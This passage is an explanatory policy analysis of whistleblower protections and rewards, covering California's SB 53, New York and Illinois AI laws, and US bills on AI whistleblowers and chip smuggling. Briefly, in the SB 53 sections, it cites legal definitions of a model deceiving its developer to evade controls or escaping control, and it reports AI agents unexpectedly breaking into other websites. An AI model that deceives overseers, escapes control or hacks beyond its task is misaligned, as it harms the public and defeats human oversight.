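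The regulators visited Washington in autumn 2013, about a year after the SEC paid its first award. Only a handful of people had qualified by then, so the regulators could fairly say that the program was unproven. But they also concluded that rewards would be unlikely to improve disclosures in Britain, which doesn't follow from a lack of evidence. They mentioned the False Claims Act only briefly, on the grounds that it covers fraud against the government, although it had a record of more than 25 years by then. However, their conclusion was about financial services, and much of the evidence in favour of rewards concerned public contracts and tax.

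Supporters of rewards can overstate their case in the same way. Whistleblower Network News reports that by 2016 South Korea had gained $117 million from more than 4,000 cases and paid whistleblowers $12 million, or about $29,000 per case for the public and $3,000 for the whistleblower. These figures cover only successful cases, so they don't show how many other people sent in wrong reports.

In 2018, the National Whistleblower Center and the European Center for Whistleblower Rights sent the Bank of England a report on the note. Woods (2018) replied in *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report*, pointing out that the regulators had written the note in response to a parliamentary commission. A note written for that purpose was unlikely to settle the question for the rest of Europe, but opponents of rewards still cite it.

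Nyreröd and Spagnolo also doubt that the Directive will improve the enforcement of EU law as much as its drafters hoped. One reason may be that protected whistleblowers can still expect to lose money. In the earlier model, if the engineer who stood to lose $500,000 had an 80 percent chance of winning full compensation, she would still expect to lose $100,000 by reporting. Protection alone therefore works best on people who already want to report but are held back by fear. They may well be the most reliable whistleblowers, but there may not be enough of them.

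### Could a European country pay?

The Directive doesn't forbid rewards. It doesn't cover registered informants, whom customs officers and similar authorities pay for information under separate procedures that keep the informants' identities secret. But someone who reports through the ordinary channels in the hope of money isn't such an informant, and their motive doesn't affect their protection. Because member states may offer whistleblowers more than the Directive requires, they could probably add reward programs to their existing laws.

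Britain, which is outside the EU, has begun to reward whistleblowers. In 2014 the FCA and PRA distinguished the payments that HMRC, the tax authority, then made to informants from rewards for whistleblowers, but the percentage scheme that HMRC adopted in late 2025 is much closer to the American model. HMRC could now provide the comparison that Europe lacks by checking random samples of tips from before and after the change and publishing how many were true.

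## California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when the company has broken no rule. It might have protected the Paris researcher in the previous section, who warned that a lawful model was too dangerous to release, if she had worked in San Francisco. The law only covers dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like the EU Directive, it offers whistleblowers no reward.

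### Which employees the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one.

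The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reserves its new rights for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
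- A catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model uses deception to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An employee who tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks should qualify. A security engineer who guards the weights probably does too, but someone who designs the chatbot's menus probably doesn't. The Institute thinks a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff, while a narrow one could cover only part of the safety team. Until a court decides, many employees can't be sure whether they qualify.

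Employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 makes this rule more useful by turning some safety promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An employee who relies on section 1102.5 could therefore report that the company had skipped a test its framework requires, but neither law protects that employee for reporting only a belief that the model is dangerous.

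Contractors have neither form of protection, although AI companies often hire them to look for flaws in models. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a confidentiality agreement can stop an outside evaluator from taking an ignored concern to the company's board, a regulator or the public. The Institute suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

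### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must come from one incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
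- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

Some very large harms fall outside this definition. The Institute notes that it leaves out a cyberattack that a person directs, whatever the damage, and may leave out hundreds of deaths if they happen in separate incidents. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) raised a similar problem with the first draft in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, giving the example of a model that causes huge losses by mismanaging an electricity grid.

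The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of such a risk. The harm need not have happened yet, because a danger can lie in the future. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, classed SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, but this seems to confuse two definitions. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

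### Where employees can report

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that it includes members of Congress. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent, whereas the EU Directive does in some circumstances.

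Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its first review. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, though state officials can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

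Large developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

An employee can use this channel with only a good-faith belief in the danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. The Institute warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them. The company could easily identify the sender, since few people may have access to the channel and the law doesn't forbid the company from looking for them.

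### If the company retaliates

In court, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Suppose a company dismisses a tester two weeks after she warns the Attorney General, and her manager has complained about the warning in an email. The email would probably satisfy the first requirement. The company could still win if it had strong evidence that it was already closing her whole department.

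She can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must grant an order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

An employee who wins can recover legal fees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law for not spelling out back pay or damages, and predicts lawsuits over what employees can claim. The Institute believes that the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, apply. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. By comparison, a large developer that breaks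 its reporting duties can owe up to $1 million per violation.

### Fabricated, mistaken and unsubstantiated reports

SB 53 offers no rewards, so nobody can earn one by inventing a danger. It protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which excludes anyone who knowingly lies. But unlike the EU Directive, it doesn't set or require a penalty for employees who knowingly make false reports. The remaining motives for making one are a grudge or the wish to keep a job.

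*More on SB 53*, from the policy newsletter Out of Control and written before the bill passed, called it a "layoff shield" because an employee who expects to lose their job could file a weak claim and ask a judge to freeze the dismissal. At AI salaries, such a delay would be worth far more than it was to the salesman in the earlier example.

The newsletter proposed requiring employees to show an initial link between the report and the dismissal. The final law arguably requires one already, since a judge must have reason to believe that the company retaliated. If managers can prove that they decided on the dismissal before the report arrived, the employee's claim should fail. As under the EU Directive, the risk is greater at a company that keeps poor records.

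Like the EU Directive, SB 53 still protects whistleblowers who make an honest, reasonable mistake, such as a tester who understandably misreads a log and reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server.

Many true reports may remain unsubstantiated because the Attorney General's staff would need technical skill and access to the model to test them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, but they don't say how many people responded. They also report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. Expertise won't solve the whole problem, since the Institute finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a dangerous company has broken no law. A true warning about lawful conduct could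 therefore end without any official finding, as a false one would.

### An engineer who sees a 2 percent risk

Suppose an engineer tests whether a company's next model could attack computer networks on its own. She estimates a 2 percent chance that the model will cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single attack. Her managers plan to release it anyway, and she wants to know whether SB 53 would protect her if she told the Attorney General.

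The engineer's job probably makes her a covered employee, and an attack without human oversight is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. It is harder to say whether a 2 percent risk is "material" and the danger "substantial", because SB 53 gives no percentage. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a material risk, but she doesn't have to show that the attack will happen or even that it is likely. That is less demanding than Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, suggested when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause that much damage.

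She can make a good argument that 2 percent is enough. A 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $20 million, and few people would board an aircraft with a 2 percent chance of crashing. The company could reply that her figure is a guess about a new technology and that a small, speculative risk isn't a substantial danger. A judge could accept either argument.

The basis for the estimate may matter as much as the number. If the model broke out of a realistic test network in two runs out of 100, and she has worked out what a similar attack would cost a real hospital chain or bank, she has evidence that others can examine, though they may disagree about how well the test represents the real world. If 2 percent is only her intuition, her grounds are much weaker, and they would be no stronger if her number were higher.

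She may also be able to make a report without proving that 2 percent is material. If the company has told the public that its tests found no significant cyber risk, she can report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If its framework promises extra safeguards after such a test result and managers have ignored the promise, she can report that. In either case she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law.

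### Does the threshold encourage silence or exaggeration?

The high threshold may keep cautious employees quiet and lead others to overstate a danger to gain legal protection. This is an inference from the law's wording, and the only direct evidence is the opinions of people who study or support whistleblowers.

Those opinions are mostly about employees staying silent. AIWI warned that a high threshold could lead to "false negatives", catastrophic risks that employees fail to report. It asked what would happen to an employee who had reasonable cause to expect only $500 million in damage, and noted that something catastrophic may at first just "look odd". AIWI was commenting on a draft that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final law keeps the draft's figure of $1 billion in damage. The Institute and Luskin also expect a chilling effect, though none of them measured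 how many employees have kept quiet.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the company will certainly dismiss the engineer unless the law protects her, and dismissal would cost her $500,000. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a court would accept a 2 percent risk as material, so an honest report has an expected cost of $200,000. If she reports the risk as 10 percent instead, she thinks the chance rises to 90 percent, and the expected cost falls to $50,000. Exaggerating therefore lowers her expected cost by $150,000, even though she would receive no reward.

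The inflated report also exposes her to another risk. The company may have her test notes, where she wrote 2 percent, and could use them to argue that she didn't believe her own report. If there is a one-in-three chance that she loses all protection as a result, the expected cost of the inflated report is also $200,000, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Written estimates made before a dispute are therefore a safeguard against exaggeration, at least when an investigator can obtain them.

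Older schemes with a threshold give the inference some indirect support. Witnesses at the Old Bailey seem to have pushed for the full charge that earned a reward, and participants in the experiment on minimum thresholds delayed their reports. An AI employee might likewise wait until a danger looked large enough to qualify. However, both cases involved money, and neither involved a forecast.

The threshold may do less harm than it seems to, because it applies to a risk and not to the employee's best estimate. Someone whose best estimate is $500 million in damage may also believe there is a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion. She can truthfully report that chance and argue that it is material. Few engineers will think of this without a lawyer, which is a good argument for AIWI's proposed protected advisory service, where employees could discuss the scale of a risk before reporting it.

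### Too narrow, or too easy to abuse?

Critics who find SB 53 too narrow compare it with laws in other industries. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards even when no one has broken a law. California's health-care law protects patients and staff who report unsafe conditions. These comparisons show that legislators could have covered more people without inventing a new kind of law, but not how accurate the additional reports would be.

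The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues for a lower standard of belief. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, he thinks a good-faith test would simplify protection and regrets that SB 53 uses it only for the anonymous internal channel. Under such a test, the engineer could report her 2 percent estimate without worrying whether a judge would find it reasonable, as long as she honestly believed it. Lessig's case is stronger because AI researchers disagree so widely about risk that a judge may struggle to say which beliefs are reasonable.

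The drawback of a good-faith standard is that it would also protect people who sincerely believe something on very poor evidence. It would not protect liars, so it would probably lead to more mistaken reports but not more fabricated ones. California would also need to define good faith as honesty alone, so that it didn't become a test of motive, as it once did in Britain.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told legislators that the law was unnecessary because existing law already protected AI employees who reported violations. They also argued that one industry shouldn't have its own rules, and that the law was vague because researchers often disagree about what is risky, so nobody could tell where the threshold lay.

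The industry groups' first argument doesn't account for dangers that break no law, which section 1102.5 doesn't cover. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger, and it is compatible with the critics' complaint that the threshold is too high, because a test can be both unclear and hard to meet. The groups asked for a clear cutoff, but setting one at a particular percentage would further strengthen the incentive to adjust an estimate.

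Some of the bill's supporters worried about abuse too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored it, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly against companies would go "really high". He also mentioned companies' fear that insiders would reveal trade secrets. He gave no evidence of how common such abuse is. The trade-secret argument is weaker for SB 53 than for a law that protects public disclosures, because SB 53 protects external reports only if they go to government. AIWI estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to report.

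### What the legislature cut

Several drafts of SB 53 and an earlier bill would have protected more people. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of risky conduct that breaks company policy but no law. It also suggested borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity.

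Legislators made most of the cuts to SB 53's whistleblower provisions between September 2 and 5, 2025, just before the final votes. They removed contractors from the provisions and limited the new rights to employees with safety duties. The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and it lists other concessions, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

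It is unclear who asked for the cuts to whistleblower protection. Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to consider how protected insiders could damage their business. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate withheld any direct correspondence. Anthropic gave technical assistance and publicly supported the bill, but that doesn't show it requested these changes.

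The bill became broader in one respect. An early draft, which LegiPlex (2025) reproduces, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final version lowered it to more than 50.

### The record since January 2026

Outsiders can learn little so far about how employees have used the law, because their reports are exempt from public-records requests. Beginning in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals for the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

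That summary may be of little use for judging how accurate the reports are, because SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to state how many reports investigators confirmed, rejected or never tested. The summary also leaves out reports from employees without safety duties and complaints that stay inside the company. If the office received only five or ten reports in a year, it might have to withhold details to avoid identifying someone. A rise from five to ten could mean that dangers had increased, that more employees knew their rights, or that more people were filing weak claims.

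The state's Department of Technology must also make annual recommendations for changing which models and developers the law covers, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The Department has no duty to review the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) recommends that companies train staff on whistleblower protections and investigate AI concerns quickly, keeping good records. Those records would help an honest company answer a false accusation. They would also help an employee show that she had raised a concern if the company later denied it.

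SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, and bills in Congress could do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. According to the California Assembly committee, the legislature first passed a version that protected employees and contractors who reported concerns. The final version has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

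New York's AI workers still have protection under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers workers who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute says that the law covers contractors and applies even if only one person is at risk of significant harm. An employee who fears that a model will kill ten people therefore has a better claim under this law than under SB 53.

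Illinois copied California with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as protecting only employees with safety duties, as California's does, with the same threshold and a similar test of reasonable belief. Both laws require an anonymous internal channel with the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California.

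| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees with safety duties | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety duties |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific danger, even to one person | Same as California |
| Anonymous channel inside large developers | Required | Not required by the RAISE Act | Required |

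The California and Illinois laws differ most clearly in how employees can enforce them. SB 53 provides for employee lawsuits, while Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, rules out private lawsuits. An Illinois employee may have another legal option, because SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, which could give investigators a second source for checking an employee's claim.

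### New York's appeal for tips

*NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI company workers to report dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct. She offered no reward. According to Mondaq, workers can use a confidential online portal, and James's office could act under the RAISE Act once it takes effect, as well as under existing laws on data security and computer hacking.

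Her appeal covers far more than SB 53's catastrophic risks. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) mentions that a few states have sued, or are considering it, after AI agents unexpectedly broke into other organisations' websites. If an agent did $2 million of damage this way, a five-hundredth of California's threshold, an employee could report it to New York as possible hacking without predicting a catastrophe. Employees have less reason to exaggerate when they can also report smaller dangers.

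The portal doesn't itself protect anyone from dismissal. A San Francisco engineer who used it to report a danger that breaks no law might have no claim under SB 53, which mentions "the Attorney General" and federal authorities but not officials of other states. She would be safer sending the same report to California's Attorney General.

Mondaq tells companies to expect that employees' concerns will reach the office "whether well-founded or not". James's earlier experience with another unpaid portal supports that warning. In October 2025 her office asked the public for information about the conduct of federal immigration officers. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* found that most of the submissions in one month were irrelevant, and many consisted of racist abuse. Staff can discard messages like that in seconds, but a detailed, mistaken report about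 an AI model would take much longer to check, and the office is still building the team to do it. In November 2026 James announced an AI enforcement unit, which will provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

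## Two bills in the US Congress: protection for AI staff and payment for reports of chip smuggling

SB 53 and its Illinois copy protect AI workers in single states. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would forbid employers across the country to punish workers who warn about AI, but it offers no reward. Senators have also voted for the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S. 1473), which would pay people who report chip smuggling and other breaches of export-control law 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects. Export-control law restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, among many other things.

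### Which warnings about AI the first bill protects

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report violations and the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

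The Senate bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

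The bill's wording on danger covers some lawful conduct. If the Paris researcher from the section on the EU Directive worked in the United States, she could argue that releasing her company's model was not an appropriate response to the danger she saw. The company would reply that it had tested the model and reduced the risks it found. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a court would have to decide whether her view was reasonable.

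The bill also has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who expects a model to kill ten people could qualify for protection. The danger has to be specific, however, so a general fear that AI will end badly probably wouldn't be enough.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work for an AI company. A nurse could qualify by reporting that her hospital ignores dangerous advice from its AI software, and so could an outside tester, whom SB 53 leaves unprotected. The bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Covering so many people should bring in true reports that SB 53 would miss, but some reports will come from people who know little about the systems involved.

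The bill protects workers who take their concerns to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or who tell a supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't protect people who go to journalists. Members of Congress may repeat an accusation in public before anyone has checked it, so a senator's announcement that an AI whistleblower has come forward is little evidence that the warning is right.

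### What the worker has to believe

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker must "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies. This is somewhat stricter than the test Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says that workers need only act in good faith and don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. A tester who decides from one strange answer that a chatbot is planning an attack may be sincere, but a court could find the belief unreasonable. Lessig's proposal for California would protect that tester because it requires only good faith.

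The bill doesn't explicitly address people who lie, but its reasonable-belief standard should deny them protection, as SB 53's does. Someone who lies to a federal agency could also be prosecuted under the general law against false statements. That law probably wouldn't cover a lie told only to a manager, although the employer would be free to dismiss the liar.

### From a complaint to double back pay

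A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the Department didn't make a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't delayed the case in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The Department would apply the burdens of proof in an existing aviation whistleblower law, which are similar to those in SB 53. OSHA handles such complaints for the Department, so its investigators might have to judge whether a researcher's fear of an AI model was reasonable.

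Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how hard retaliation can be to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing would help her show that her objections contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then need strong evidence for its own account. Evidence about the dismissal would not settle whether the product was dangerous.

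Workers who win would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year and is out of work for two years loses $800,000 in pay and could recover $1.6 million. If she thinks she has an even chance of proving retaliation, she expects to recover $800,000, the same as her loss. With ordinary back pay, she would expect to recover only half her loss. Doubling the award therefore makes up for the risk that an honest worker loses the case.

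Double back pay also makes a weak claim more valuable. The salesman in the earlier example earned $6,000 a month and expected to lose his job for poor work. If he then spent two years unemployed, and there were a 10 percent chance that a court would wrongly blame his dismissal on a report, double back pay would be worth $28,800 to him, compared with $14,400 for ordinary back pay. He would still need an accusation that a reasonable person could believe. The bill therefore creates some financial incentive, but it depends on proving retaliation rather than on the value of the information.

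No contract can take these rights away, and an employer can't force a worker into private arbitration before a complaint. The bill would have only partly helped Kokotajlo. It covers retaliation after employment ends, so a company would probably be breaking the law if it withheld a former employee's equity because he had reported to a regulator. But Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill protects only reports to the government or within the company.

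### The case for the AI bill and the objections to it

Supporters argue mainly that fear keeps AI workers quiet. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, said that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from going to the federal government. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that AI employees probably know more than anyone else about the industry's risks.

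These are good reasons to expect more true reports. But protection led to unfounded reports in the Hamburg experiment, and the bill's reasonable-belief standard would have to keep such reports out.

The industry groups that opposed SB 53 called its standard vague because researchers disagree about what is risky. That objection is stronger against the Senate bill. SB 53 lists three kinds of dangerous conduct and gives numbers for the harm, while a court applying the Senate bill would have little guidance on what "substantial" and "appropriately" mean. But the Senate bill gives employees less reason to inflate an estimate, because no particular number would qualify them for protection.

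Sayidali and colleagues criticise the current proposals from the other side and want Congress to expand them.

### Where the AI bill stands

Grassley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. A matching House bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Later, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Senate health committee's chairman, to support the bill.

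Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on November 5.

In October the National Whistleblower Center asked supporters to contact their representatives about a bill "pending house approval", which could suggest that the Senate had already passed it. But Legal 500 mentions only an attempt to pass it there, and the Center may have meant the House version.

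Bills that haven't become law lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Half of the bill's original sponsors were Democrats, so the change of control won't necessarily end its chances of passing.

### Federal safety bills that could displace state protections

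Another group of bills could weaken the protection that AI workers already have. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

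If Congress replaced all of SB 53 without copying its employee protections, a San Francisco engineer who warned of a lawful but catastrophic risk could lose the right to sue over retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill that gap if Congress also passed it. New York's workers face less risk because their main protection comes from a general whistleblower law, not a law about AI models.

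The sponsors later split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Saxena says was introduced on July 23. It would require companies that train those models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

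These duties could help whistleblowers indirectly. Someone who reports that a company hid a safety incident would be alleging a breach of federal law, which is easier to check than a claim that the company is reckless. Investigators could also compare the employee's account with the outside reviewers' records.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws that are less strict. This would make SB 53's employee protections more likely to remain in force, though lawyers could argue over which law was stricter if the federal one had tougher safety rules but weaker rights for workers. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

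### Who could be paid for reporting smuggled chips

The chip bill has a narrower target and a simpler test, which is whether someone broke export-control law. Despite its title, it covers all exports the law controls, from chips to machine tools.

Nearly anyone could earn an award, including people who aren't American citizens. The whistleblower must offer information from their own knowledge or analysis before any official asks for it. The information must also be new to the Commerce Department, which enforces the rules, and lead to a fine. The bill excludes federal employees who are only doing their jobs, and individuals on certain government blacklists. An employee of a blacklisted company who isn't personally listed could apparently still qualify.

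This openness matters because many witnesses to smuggling live abroad. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026. The bill also forbids retaliation, but a Singaporean whose local employer fired her might struggle to use an American employment law against it. She could still receive an award. Payment may therefore be the only useful incentive Congress can offer some of the best-placed witnesses.

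Under the bill, compliance staff, outside auditors and certain company officers generally can't earn an award for what they learn in those roles, and nobody can earn one for information obtained through a crime. These restrictions don't apply if the person reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm, or that the company was obstructing an investigation. They also stop applying 120 days after the person reports the information to a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer. Read literally, the 120-day exception covers even someone who stole the evidence, which Congress may not intend.

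The waiting period could expose an auditor to retaliation. The bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary of Commerce. An auditor who has told only her manager might not meet that definition if the company dismisses her on day 60, while she is still waiting.

### An award on a $20 million fine

A warehouse manager in Singapore might discover that a customer is relabelling servers that contain restricted chips and sending them to China. If she reported it, and the Commerce Department fined the customer $20 million but could collect only $12 million, her award would be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million, because the percentage applies to the money collected. If she and a colleague reported it jointly, they would have to split the award equally, even if she had supplied nearly all the evidence.

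The Secretary would set the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" pay an award, so someone who meets every condition might still receive nothing.

That discretion affects whether she reports. If reporting would cost her $500,000 in lost work and she has a one-in-five chance of an award, her expected award is $720,000 at the top rate but only $240,000 at the bottom rate. On average, she would gain by reporting at the top rate and lose at the bottom rate, but she can't know beforehand which rate she'll get.

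The version of the chip-smuggling bill that the Senate passed on May 20, 2026, sets no minimum fine for an award. A $400,000 fine, if fully collected, would yield an award of between $40,000 and $120,000, whereas the SEC pays nothing in cases of $1 million or less. Whistleblowers therefore don't need to wait for a small case to grow before reporting it. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suspect that schemes with low caps mostly attract people with little to lose, and the same may be true of the bill's small awards.

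The bill is less clear about rewards for reports that prevent smuggling. It says that the program should reward information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but the clause on awards mentions only fines. If the manager reported early enough for officials to seize the servers at the port, she might earn nothing unless the government also fined someone for the attempt.

The awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would receive the fines from cases that whistleblowers made possible. The fund would also pay for investigating reports and running the website where people submit them. Once all awards were paid, the Commerce Department could spend some of the remaining money on general enforcement, and the rest would go to the Treasury at the end of the year. The Department would therefore have a financial interest in whistleblowers being right,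 just as New York City has a financial interest in fines for idling trucks. An accused exporter would want a chance to respond before officials whose department benefits from the fine decide the case.

### Rules against false export reports

Whistleblowers can receive an award only for information they submitted under penalty of perjury. Someone who knowingly reports false information also loses protection from retaliation. The bill doesn't require the whistleblower's belief to be reasonable, so it seems to protect honest workers even when they had poor grounds for an accusation. In that respect it is more generous than the AI bill.

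People can report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, but the Secretary may require their name before paying a reward. Someone who lies to get the money might therefore have to identify themselves to the officials they deceived, though someone who only wants to damage a competitor could stay anonymous.

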